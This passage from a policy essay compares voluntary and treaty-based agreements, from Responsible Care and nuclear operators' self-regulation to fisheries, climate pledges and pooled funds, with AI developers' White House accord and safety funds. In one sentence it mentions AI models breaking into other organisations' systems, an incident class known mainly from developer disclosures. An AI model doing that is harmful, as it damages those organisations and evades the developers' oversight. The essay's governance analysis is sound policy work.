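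Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of many studies in 2008 and found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did not, on average, improve more than non-participants. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) combines 103 studies of 23 programmes and finds that how much participants improve depends on how rigorous a programme's internal rules are. Some programmes therefore work better than the disappointing average, although the results for Responsible Care suggest that adding a certifier does not by itself make a programme rigorous.

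Coglianese and Nash also conclude that where studies find voluntary programmes have an effect, it is generally small. The most effective programmes have been backed by community pressure and a credible threat of regulation. The companies that join tend to be large and heavily regulated, with high toxic releases, so they have the most to gain from pleasing a regulator. Some programmes reward them directly. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report that companies certified under Mexico's Clean Industry Program can delay inspections and possible fines.

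Voluntary programmes can also be expensive to run. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. Coglianese and Nash warn that such programmes may also reduce the pressure on politicians to pass stronger rules by giving the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the companies that ran US nuclear plants set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against all the companies.

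The institute sends inspectors into its members' plants and rates what they find. It shows the ratings to the companies' chief executives, so those with badly run plants are embarrassed in front of their peers. The ratings also affect a plant's insurance. Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure, but its members were comparing scores they had given themselves.

The institute also had a powerful regulator behind it, so it did not need to impose penalties itself. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice chosen to show its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. The commission could then inspect the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

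Rees considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and no US plant had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island in the fifteen years before his book appeared. But such accidents are so rare that fifteen years without one is weak evidence that the risk fell. Regulation also improved after 1979, in response to the same accident. Economists cannot separate the institute's effect from that of regulation as they did for chemicals, because there were no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in industries with few companies, where nearly all of them adopt a programme at the same time.

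Unlike the chemical case, which has measured results, the nuclear case therefore relies on a plausible account of how the institute changed managers' behaviour. King and Lenox draw a hypothesis from the contrast, suggesting that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it.

### How AI developers compare

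| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | White House accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | A small number of power companies | Six companies |
| Who checks them | Each company scores itself | The institute's inspectors | An auditor that each company hires |
| Regulator behind the programme | None that enforced the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |
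| Competition between members | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense |

Like nuclear power, AI has few firms, so the six companies in the accord can watch one another closely and would notice a careless member. But nuclear operators faced limited competition, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. An AI developer that explains exactly how its safeguards failed may help a rival or delay its own next release. The small number of firms also makes the accord harder to evaluate, because all six signed on the same day and few comparable developers stayed out.

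Harm from AI is much harder to measure than harm from chemicals. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required every large plant to report the same substances in the same way, and they observe that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No such register exists for AI. Much of what is known about models breaking into other organisations' systems comes from developers' own disclosures, and a developer that looks harder for incidents will report more of them. The US task force's planned system for reporting breaches could be a first step towards a register if it also covered developers that have not signed the accord and used the same definition of an incident for all of them.

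Until then, most evidence on AI companies will be about their procedures. Responsible Care shows the risk of relying on such evidence, because its members could report steady progress on the programme's codes while their pollution fell no faster than that of non-members.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to care about one another's conduct. Nash writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. AI developers may be approaching that position after the incidents of 2026. Lenox adds that companies share a reputation only to the extent that outsiders cannot tell them apart. If outsiders can, a careful company benefits from its own record and has less need of a joint programme.

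The scorecards already compare AI companies' published frameworks and test results, but outsiders can see far less of how well a company monitors its agents or protects its model weights. In those areas a company gets little credit for being better than its rivals and may suffer for their failures, so it has a reason to want a joint programme. But those are also the areas where a careless company can most easily use membership to conceal poor practice. The proposed AI standards body would be more like the nuclear institute if its inspectors could examine the companies' internal practices and report what they found to a regulator.

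## Non-binding agreements on fisheries, pollution and climate

Governments have no regulator above them, whereas the nuclear operators' institute could show a bad assessment to a federal regulator. So when governments promise one another to catch fewer fish or cut their emissions, they are in much the same position as AI companies. But governments have been making such promises for decades, and scientists have measured many of the results.

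Some of these agreements are legally binding treaties. A treaty can still have optional targets, like the Paris climate agreement, or no penalty for a breach, like the South-East Asian agreement on smoke from land and forest fires.

| Agreement | Legal status | Who checks progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea declarations, from 1984 | Not binding | Ministers, who compare national reports at each conference | Phosphorus roughly halved, nitrogen target missed |
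| Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries, 1995 | Not binding | Each government assesses itself | No country scored 70% in an outside review |
| South-East Asian haze agreement, 2002 | Binding, without penalties | Governments, with satellite data from a regional centre | Severe haze in 2015 and again in 2019 |
| Aichi biodiversity targets, 2010 | Non-binding targets under a treaty | Governments, in national reports | None of the 20 fully met by 2020 |
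| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Binding treaty, non-binding national targets | Experts, who review national reports | Pledges amount to a quarter to a third of the cut needed by 2035 |

### A fishing code without outside inspectors

In 1995, member governments of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) agreed on a voluntary Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries. Among other things, it asks them to shrink oversized fleets, catch fewer unwanted species and act before a fish stock collapses. The code goes much further than the binding treaties on fishing. *Safe Conduct?* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues, 2008) reports that most experts think the code would solve most of the world's serious fishery problems if countries applied it widely.

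The FAO is responsible for monitoring progress, but it let governments assess themselves without a fixed method. By February 2003 its fisheries committee had noted only sixteen case studies. Some governments also sent long reports on subjects such as fish farming and trade, which could distract from how they managed their fleets.

Pitcher and colleagues turned the code's article on managing fisheries into 44 questions and scored 53 countries on each from 0 to 10. Those countries land more than 95% of the world's reported marine catch. In 2009 they published a short version, "Not honouring the code", in *Nature*.

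No country reached 70%, the threshold for good compliance. Only six (Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia) were within the margin of error of 60%. Twenty-eight scored below 40%, which counted as a fail, and Common Dreams (2009) reports that those countries land more than 40% of the world's catch.

Countries scored about 8 percentage points higher for their laws and plans than for carrying them out. More than 90% were failing to deal with excess fishing capacity. Under the code, governments should also set a limit for each stock, below which they take drastic action such as closing the fishery. More than half of the countries scored two or less out of ten for using these limits, which work much like the thresholds in AI safety frameworks. Nine countries, including China, India and Russia, were clearly better at estimating how much fish they could safely take than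 at using those estimates to manage catches.

Poor administration explains part of this, since countries with better independent ratings of government quality scored higher. But Namibia did about as well as Norway, while many European Union countries with ample money and expertise had disappointing scores. Pitcher and colleagues blame the low political priority of fishing. Each government also has an incentive to free ride when others restrain their fleets.

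Pitcher told Global Issues' *ENVIRONMENT* (2009) he was confident that fish stocks would have begun to recover if countries had complied. That is his expert judgment, since no country complied fully. The scores also cannot show how much difference the code made, because they use data from 2003 to 2005 and nobody had scored the same countries before 1995. The code did have some effect on legislation, as many later national laws contain its recommendations. The conservation group WWF, which has an interest in stricter fishing rules, co-sponsored the review, but independent experts checked most of the country scores.

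### Twenty biodiversity targets for 2020

Governments adopted the twenty Aichi targets in Japan in 2010, under the UN's biodiversity treaty. The targets included at least halving the rate at which the world loses natural habitats and protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea. The treaty is binding, but no individual country had a duty to reach any of the targets. Each country set its own national targets and reported on them.

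In 2020 the treaty's secretariat concluded in its fifth *Global Biodiversity Outlook* that the world had fully met none of the twenty global targets and partly met six. Governments reported that they expected to meet or exceed more than a third of their national targets, but fewer than a quarter of all national targets matched the global ones well in scope and ambition. A government could therefore meet its own targets even though the global ones were missed.

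The wording seems to have mattered. Elizabeth Green and colleagues asked experts in 2019 to rate each part of the targets, then compared the ratings with reported progress. Governments had made more progress on the parts rated measurable, unambiguous and realistic. Progress did not depend on how ambitious a part was. This doesn't prove that clear wording causes progress, since it may be easier to write a clear target for an easy task. For example, governments came close to the percentages of land and sea to be protected, which they can reach by drawing lines on a map, but did much less to make sure that the protected areas were in the right places and well managed.

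### Smoke across South-East Asia

Landowners in Indonesia burn forest and drained peat to clear land for crops such as oil palm, and in dry years the smoke drifts over Singapore and Malaysia. The region's governments agreed on a voluntary action plan in 1997 and followed it with a binding treaty in 2002. The treaty requires members to prevent such fires, monitor them and help one another put them out.

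Indonesia, the source of most of the smoke, did not ratify the treaty until 2014. The next year it had some of its worst fires on record, which burned about 2.6 million hectares and, the World Bank estimated, cost the country $16 billion. The fires were partly due to a strong El Niño, which reduces rainfall in the region, so 2015 alone is not a fair measure of the treaty's effect. But severe haze returned in 2019, shortly before the date by which the governments had hoped to be free of it.

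Burning is the cheapest way to clear land, and the people who save money by it bear only a small part of the harm. The treaty does little to change that because it sets no penalties, leaves disputes to negotiation, and lets other countries help fight a fire only if the country where it is burning agrees. In 2014 Singapore passed its own law allowing it to fine companies that cause haze there from abroad, but it needs evidence from Indonesian territory to do so.

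### National climate pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a legally binding treaty, according to Eos. It requires countries to submit a national pledge every five years and to report on their progress, but not to reach the target they set in the pledge. Technical experts review the reports, all members take stock of their combined progress every five years, and a committee helps countries that fall behind but cannot punish them.

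Many countries submitted their pledges late, even though submitting one is binding. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but only 60 members, fewer than a third, had submitted one by the end of September, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). By August 2026 the UN had received 127 new pledges on behalf of 154 members.

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest *Emissions Gap Report*, which compares the pledges with what is needed. On the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the emissions cuts relative to 2025.

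| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed for the most ambitious path | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if every country keeps its pledge | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even full compliance would therefore achieve only a quarter to a third of the cut needed by 2035. It would lead to warming of about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies.

If countries keep all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above the most ambitious path. According to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap would be 25 billion tonnes if measured against the path in UNEP's 2025 report, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. UNEP had good reason to drop that path, since nobody can follow it any more, but the 9-billion-tonne difference comes from the change of path rather than from emissions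 cuts.

The gap between countries' pledges and what their policies will achieve also appears to have narrowed. The Mail & Guardian reports that this is largely because the United States left the agreement, so UNEP removed its pledge from the calculation. Removing this large unmet pledge makes the remaining members look more compliant. The outlook for warming is worse than a year earlier, and NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes this to the US withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

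The longer trend is more encouraging. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were for 3°C to 3.5°C of warming. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Some of this improvement came from policy. UNEP reviewed more than 220 policy evaluations and found that measures in the electricity sector had reduced emissions by an average of 9% compared with no measures, and carbon taxes and trading schemes by 5% to 13%. But solar capacity also grew seven times as fast as UNEP's 2015 scenarios had projected, and countries would have bought cheap solar panels without a treaty. Nobody knows how many of the policies governments adopted because of Paris, so the agreement's contribution could be anywhere from very little to most of the improvement.

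### Why high compliance can be a bad sign

Under current policies, only six members of the G20 group of large economies will probably meet their unconditional targets for 2030: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve. India's target, for example, limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise. Being on track therefore doesn't show that these six countries are the most committed to the climate.

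Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a general argument of this kind in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars attributed most breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity or unforeseen change. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness rather than punishment, which is costly and often hurts countries that have done nothing wrong.

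Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion drawn from it, because high compliance may show only that the promises were shallow. They compare states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time and may make no more mistakes than before only because they have switched to easier music. States choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break.

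Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is close to additionality, except that it concerns what the text requires, not what the members end up doing. As a rough stand-in for what states would have done, they suggest either the situation when states signed or the earlier trend projected forward.

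A model of tariffs illustrates why deeper agreements should need stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement, and each values the next period at 95% of the current one. The more they agree to cut, the more each gains by cheating, and this gain rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

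The historical evidence mostly suggests that countries keep agreements that demand little of them, and that more ambitious agreements need enforcement. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, so it was easy to keep. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, which unclear wording can't easily explain. In world trade, governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers while making violations easier to punish.

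Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though they suspect that the Soviet collapse would have led to many of those cuts anyway. They also cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer only recorded reductions that countries were already willing to make. That may be true of the original 1987 protocol, but governments later tightened it into a nearly complete ban on the main chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so its later success is compatible with the idea that deep agreements need enforcement.

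AI Central makes the same argument about AI when it complains that the White House accord calls for what companies already do. This can be tested by comparing the accord with what each company was doing in August 2026, and what it was already on course to do, before counting in 2027 how many have complied.

The fishing code shows that demanding terms do not guarantee that governments will change what they do. Governments could agree to the code because they expected nobody to hold them to it, and most did not carry it out.

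### The North Sea declarations

The cleanup of the North Sea suggests that unenforced promises are not always shallow or broken. Factories and cities on its coasts and rivers discharged waste into it, and two binding treaties from the 1970s had made little difference. Any member could hold up a decision under these treaties, so the rules tended to match what the least willing government would accept.

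Environment ministers from the North Sea countries began meeting in 1984. At their second conference, in London in 1987, eight countries declared that between 1985 and 1995 they would cut both the nutrients reaching sensitive parts of the sea and the dangerous substances carried by rivers by about 50%. They also set dates for ending the dumping of industrial waste and the burning of waste on ships. None of these commitments was legally binding. The studies in a 1998 book edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, judged the declarations more ambitious than the binding rules on North Sea pollution and quicker to produce results.

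Because the declarations had no legal force, ministers could promise more. They did not have to wait for parliaments to ratify the declarations or worry that a court would hold them to a target they were not sure they could meet. But the promises were also unusually precise, with a number, a base year and a deadline. Ministers compared one another's results at the next conference, so a minister who had done nothing would have to explain this to colleagues and the press.

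Countries stopped burning waste at sea in 1991, ahead of schedule. Most cut phosphorus pollution by about half, largely through better sewage treatment and phosphate-free detergents, but nitrogen pollution fell by only about a quarter. Much of the nitrogen comes from farms, and few governments were willing to make farmers use much less fertiliser and manure. The declarations therefore worked much better where the solution was technical and the cost was spread across many households.

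The North Sea is a favourable case. The countries were few and rich, and their voters cared about the subject, especially after a huge algal bloom and the deaths of thousands of seals in 1988. Governments also soon wrote many of the promises into binding rules, and in 1991 the European Community passed laws on sewage and farm nitrates that it could enforce in court. The declarations show that a non-binding promise can be ambitious and get action started, but the later laws probably account for some of the results.

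### Commons that users govern themselves

Fishers, farmers and herders have sometimes kept a shared resource in good condition for centuries without a government to make them do it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared such cases with others that had failed and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
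3. The people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors check both the users and the resource, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects their right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

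At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. They agreed to list the usable sites, draw lots for them every September and move along one site each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Monitoring takes almost no effort, because a fisher who cheats has to take a site assigned to someone else that day, and that person will be there to object.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such systems and found good support for the eight principles. Users made their own rules, but those who broke them faced penalties, at first perhaps only embarrassment. The principles therefore do not support relying on promises without consequences.

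The White House accord has only six companies, and they know one another, but they have no monitors who answer to the group and no agreed penalties. A more basic difference is that Alanya's fishers suffer if they ruin their own fishery, while much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the companies, just as smoke from Indonesian fires harms people in Singapore.

### Why a treaty alone would not fix this

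Pitcher and colleagues recommended turning the core of the fishing code into a binding agreement, which seems sensible given their results. But binding treaties also have a poor record. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects, pooled the 82 of higher quality, and stated their main result in the paper's title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022).

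Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, as they consistently worked. For treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects, enforcement was the only design feature governments control that showed potential to make them more effective. Hoffman and colleagues therefore doubt the value of treaties that cover subjects other than trade and finance and have no means of enforcement. The haze agreement is one such treaty, and its ratification gave Indonesia's neighbours no power to stop the fires.

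The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialisation, which changed what officials and their peers regarded as normal conduct, rather than through slower legal processes. This is mildly encouraging for non-binding agreements, because ministers at a North Sea conference or chief executives at a nuclear safety meeting can put that kind of pressure on one another without a treaty. However, the review studied only treaties, so it does not show that non-binding promises work as well. Many of the underlying studies also face selection effects.

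For AI, this means a law or treaty that merely repeated the White House accord would be little improvement. Somebody would also need the power to check compliance and penalize companies that fall short.

### How these agreements failed

The failures have five main causes, three of which are already common in AI.

- Vague targets. Pitcher and colleagues found much of the fishing code so loosely worded that they had to rewrite it as questions before they could score anyone. AI companies have made many promises of this kind, including "robust" controls in the White House accord and limits on "severe" risks in safety frameworks.
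- Self-reporting. Governments claimed to comply with the fishing code, and outsiders then found that none of them fully did. Most of what the public knows about AI companies' safeguards likewise comes from the companies, although external evaluators have begun to check some of it.
- No baseline. Nobody measured how countries managed their fisheries before the code, so nobody can say how much it improved them. The scores for the White House commitments of 2023 have the same gap.
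- Non-participants who gain. Indonesia stayed out of the haze treaty for twelve years while its landowners went on saving money by burning. AI companies clearly fear something similar, since OpenAI's framework has an exception for careless rivals and Anthropic's pledge to pause gave way to a condition about its lead. Several developers have also declined to sign commitments, but there is no well-documented case of one that gained customers or a technical lead by doing so.
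- Deadlines beyond the promiser's term. Most countries with a net-zero target have set it for 2050, according to National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026), when few of today's leaders will still be in office. A new US president has already abandoned his predecessor's pledge. This is rare in AI so far, because most promises fall due within months. The closest example is OpenAI's promise of computing power over four years, made to a team that lasted ten months.

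## Pooled funds for shared problems outside AI

A new government can cancel its predecessor's funding pledge as easily as its pledge to cut emissions. To deal with this risk, some governments and companies that pay into funds for shared problems agree on a formula that sets everyone's share, while others let each contributor choose an amount.

| Fund or promise | Who sets each contribution | Amount promised or sought | Late or missing |
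|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer, 1991–1993 | A formula | $234.9 million | $24.5 million |
| Green Climate Fund, two US pledges | Each donor | $6 billion | $4 billion withdrawn |
| Climate finance for developing countries | Nobody, because rich countries made a joint promise | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Reached in 2022, by OECD figures |
| UNEP's Environment Fund, 2004 | Each donor, guided by suggested amounts | $58.9 million | $4.8 million |
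| Open-source security plan, 2022 | Each company | About $150 million over two years | About $120 million not pledged at the launch |

### The ozone fund and its formula

Developing countries were reluctant to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer unless richer countries helped pay. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol therefore set up the Multilateral Fund. It pays "incremental costs", such as the extra expense for a refrigerator factory that switches from a banned gas to a permitted one.

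The richer members divide the cost using the UN scale of assessments, which sets each country's share of the UN's own budget mostly according to national income. If the donors' percentages add up to 80 and one donor has 8, that donor owes a tenth of the total. The members negotiate a new total every three years, after a panel of technical experts has estimated how much developing countries will need.

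The formula saves the donors from arguing about shares, but they can still agree on a small total. In November 2026 they settled on $695 million for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Only $360 million was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier. The panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. For 2021–2023 the donors had agreed on $475 million in new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). New contributions fell by about a quarter between those two periods without any donor having to refuse its share.

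The donors had a reasonable case for paying less. The previous round, for 2024–2026, was a record $965 million, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records Australia and the United States saying it far exceeded what developing countries needed. Several donors wanted the panel to use countries' actual consumption of the chemicals instead of the maximum the treaty allows. The panel also conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming 19 developing countries would ratify the treaty's latest amendment. In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency drew the opposite conclusion from the unspent money, which it called "missed opportunities". Both sides agree that the fund has had trouble spending what it has, and more dependable contributions would not fix that.

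Donors also know fairly precisely what their money buys. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out the terms for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. A country that wants money must commit to a first cut of at least 10% and report on its progress before it gets the next instalment. For factories that make domestic refrigerators, the standard limit is $13.76 per kilogram of the gases they stop using.

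However, donors did not pay everything they owed under the formula. In the fund's first three years, they paid $210.4 million of the $234.9 million due, or about 90%, according to figures UNEP gave the treaty's members in 2003. Some donors were probably unable to pay. In the early 1990s the members adopted decisions on the "temporary difficulties" of Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland, whose economies were in upheaval after communism. But in 2003 the fund's executive committee was still worried about slow payment and reminded donors to try to pay by 1 June each year.

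At the meeting that agreed the record round, some delegations questioned whether contributions were legally binding, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35* (2023). The three-year timetable can also slip. Because of the pandemic, members did not agree on the 2021–2023 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period.

### Withdrawn pledges at the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Each donor decides how much to give. The fund has raised far more than the ozone fund, with about $10.3 billion pledged in its first round alone.

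The United States made the largest first-round pledge, $3 billion, under President Obama. His government paid $1 billion and President Trump withheld the rest, which contributed to a shortfall that other countries struggled to fill, according to Courthouse News' *Pledges for Global Climate Fund Reach $11 Billion* (2019). President Biden's government paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more for 2024 to 2027. In February 2025 the second Trump government cancelled the outstanding $4 billion. Mersie (2025) reported in *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing* that no donor had rescinded a pledge to the fund before. The Green Climate Fund (2026) announced that the United States had left the fund in January 2026 and given up its seat on the board. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that Britain, another large donor, told the fund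 in May that it would cut its contribution.

The fund's own account of its first round shows very little of this. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists $9.32 billion as announced and $9.31 billion as confirmed, which looks like an almost perfect record. But the original announced total was $10.3 billion. The difference is about the size of the last $1 billion of Obama's pledge, so the fund has apparently removed the cancelled money from the total. With that money included, donors confirmed about 90% of what they had promised.

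That is about the same rate as in the ozone fund's first round, which suggests that a formula does not guarantee payment. The bigger difference is how much damage one donor can do by not paying. The UN caps any country's share of its budget at 22%, whereas the Green Climate Fund depends on what its largest donors choose to give. The American pledge was nearly a quarter of the roughly $12.8 billion pledged for 2024–2027.

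The United States left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026 but was still negotiating over the ozone fund's budget in July. The ozone fund sets each country's share by a formula, and a government may find that harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge made by a political opponent. But the ozone fund also costs the United States much less, and American chemical companies sell the replacement gases, so it is impossible to tell from one country's behaviour how much of the difference the formula explains.

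### The promise of $100 billion a year

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries jointly promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks the total. By its figures, the rich countries mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so they met the target two years late.

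The promise did not divide the $100 billion among countries, so when the total fell short, each government could blame the others. Researchers have since estimated each country's share from factors such as income and past emissions, and have generally found the United States furthest behind, but no government has accepted those shares.

Governments also had not agreed what to count. The OECD counts loans, which made up about two-thirds of the public money in 2022, at their full value. It also includes private investment that public money helped to attract. The charity Oxfam counts only the benefit of a loan to the borrower and is stricter about how much of each project concerns the climate. It put the real value for 2022 at no more than $35 billion. If a government lent $100 million on terms that saved the borrower $20 million compared with an ordinary loan, the OECD would record $100 million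 and Oxfam at most $20 million.

Oxfam's method is better for measuring what the donor gave up. The OECD's has some merit for measuring what a project received, because a country that could not borrow elsewhere may still gain a great deal from an ordinary loan. But donors used figures for what projects received to claim credit for having given up that much themselves. The cloud credits that Amazon offered the Alignment Project raise the same problem on a small scale.

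The Copenhagen text also promised "new and additional" money but set no baseline for measuring it. A government could therefore relabel part of its existing aid budget as climate finance and count it in full.

### Monitoring and research under one air-pollution treaty

Most comparisons between funds can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effects of the funds' other differences. A European treaty on air pollution comes closer to a fair test, because its members pay for one kind of science by formula and another voluntarily. It is also the best match for AI safety research, since the money buys knowledge that every member can use.

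Governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, when acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. Its monitoring programme, EMEP, collects measurements from stations across Europe and calculates how much of the pollution in each country comes from each of its neighbours. At first EMEP relied on voluntary contributions and temporary support from UNEP. In the preamble to a 1984 protocol, the members noted that this money had not been enough to support the full programme and that UNEP's share would soon end.

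The protocol (text on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties) replaced that arrangement with mandatory annual contributions from every member in the area that EMEP covers. Members could pay in kind, but only Belarus did so in 2003, according to UNECE (2004), the UN body that serves as the treaty's secretariat. Canada and the United States are outside the area and contributed voluntarily. By 2008 the members were calculating the mandatory shares from the UN scale, much as in the ozone fund. Some members still paid late, and UNECE (2008) listed the contributions outstanding that September.

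Research on the effects of pollution, which covers damage to forests, lakes, crops, buildings and people's health, had no such protection. Countries volunteered to lead each subject and pay for a research centre, and other members could send money if they wished. In December 2001, seventeen years after the monitoring protocol, the members were still looking for ways to cover essential coordination costs that the protocol did not fund. UNECE's report of the meeting includes the decision and the recommendation they adopted on financing for the next three years. Under the recommendation, each government could still choose to pay nothing.

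The history of EMEP is therefore decent evidence for mandatory shares. The programme had too little money when governments paid voluntarily, and the formula then gave it a regular income for decades. But governments may have agreed to the formula partly because they had come to need the results more and so were more willing to pay. Each wanted to know how much pollution its neighbours were sending, and they could hardly negotiate cuts without figures that all sides accepted.

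The voluntary research was also useful. Governments used its estimates of critical loads, the most pollution an ecosystem can absorb without lasting harm, to set national limits on sulphur in 1994. But the research depended on a few countries that were willing to host it, and the others benefited for little or nothing.

An AI safety fund could easily end up divided the same way, with regular money for the tests developers need for their safety frameworks and much less for research on harms their products might cause over many years.

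### Carmakers and their regulator

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution, especially from vehicles, affects people's health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers have funded it jointly since 1980. They often disagree about how strict pollution rules should be, and each would distrust research that only the other had paid for. The companies also needed the research because a 1977 law barred them from using emission controls that themselves created an unreasonable health risk.

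The Health Effects Institute has several safeguards against influence from its funders. According to its *HEI Sponsors* page, it typically receives "balanced funding" from the two sides, so neither can gain control by paying more. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a second, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the review committee's comments along with the findings, whether or not the funders will like them. It also takes no position on what the rules should be, which makes it harder to accuse of taking sides. The website menu of HEI Energy, an affiliate that studies oil and gas development, also lists separate research and review committees.

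How well such rules work depends on how the institute acts when a finding is unwelcome. The best-known test came in the 1990s, after two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA used the studies to justify a stricter standard in 1997, and industry groups, suspecting flaws, demanded the underlying data. The institute arranged for independent scientists to get the confidential records and repeat the analysis. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original results, which were unwelcome to the industry that had paid for half of the institute's work.

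By 2011 the Health Effects Institute (HEI) had funded more than 250 studies, and the EPA had just awarded it another $25 million, according to EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). It is still operating after more than 45 years, according to its *2025 HEI Annual Report* (2025). HigherGov, a database of US grants, lists an EPA award towards HEI's plan for 2025 to 2030.

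The public half of the institute's funding looks less secure than it used to. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, one of the institute's listed sponsors. Matched funding makes such a loss worse, because companies that contribute to match government money have a good excuse to pay less when that money stops.

Neither of the main AI funds has this kind of balance. The AI Safety Fund has no public funder, and the Alignment Project does not require public and corporate contributions to match.

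### Open-source security after Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time.

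Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or about $3.9 million in total. This was a tiny sum for them, but it paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported several other neglected projects.

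The promises had an end date but didn't specify what would happen afterwards. In 2020 the foundation replaced the initiative with a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation. The next emergency came in December 2021, with a flaw in Log4j, another free program that volunteers maintained and big companies used widely. In May 2022 the new body presented a two-year plan costing about $150 million. Six companies initially pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the plan's cost.

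Companies depended on this software and had seen what a flaw could cost them, so the case for contributing to the fund was about as strong as it could be. They still paid mostly when they were frightened, and each could benefit from repairs that others paid for. AI developers also had frightening incidents in the summer of 2026, which might make it easier to raise money for safety research now than in a year without them.

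### What goes with steady money

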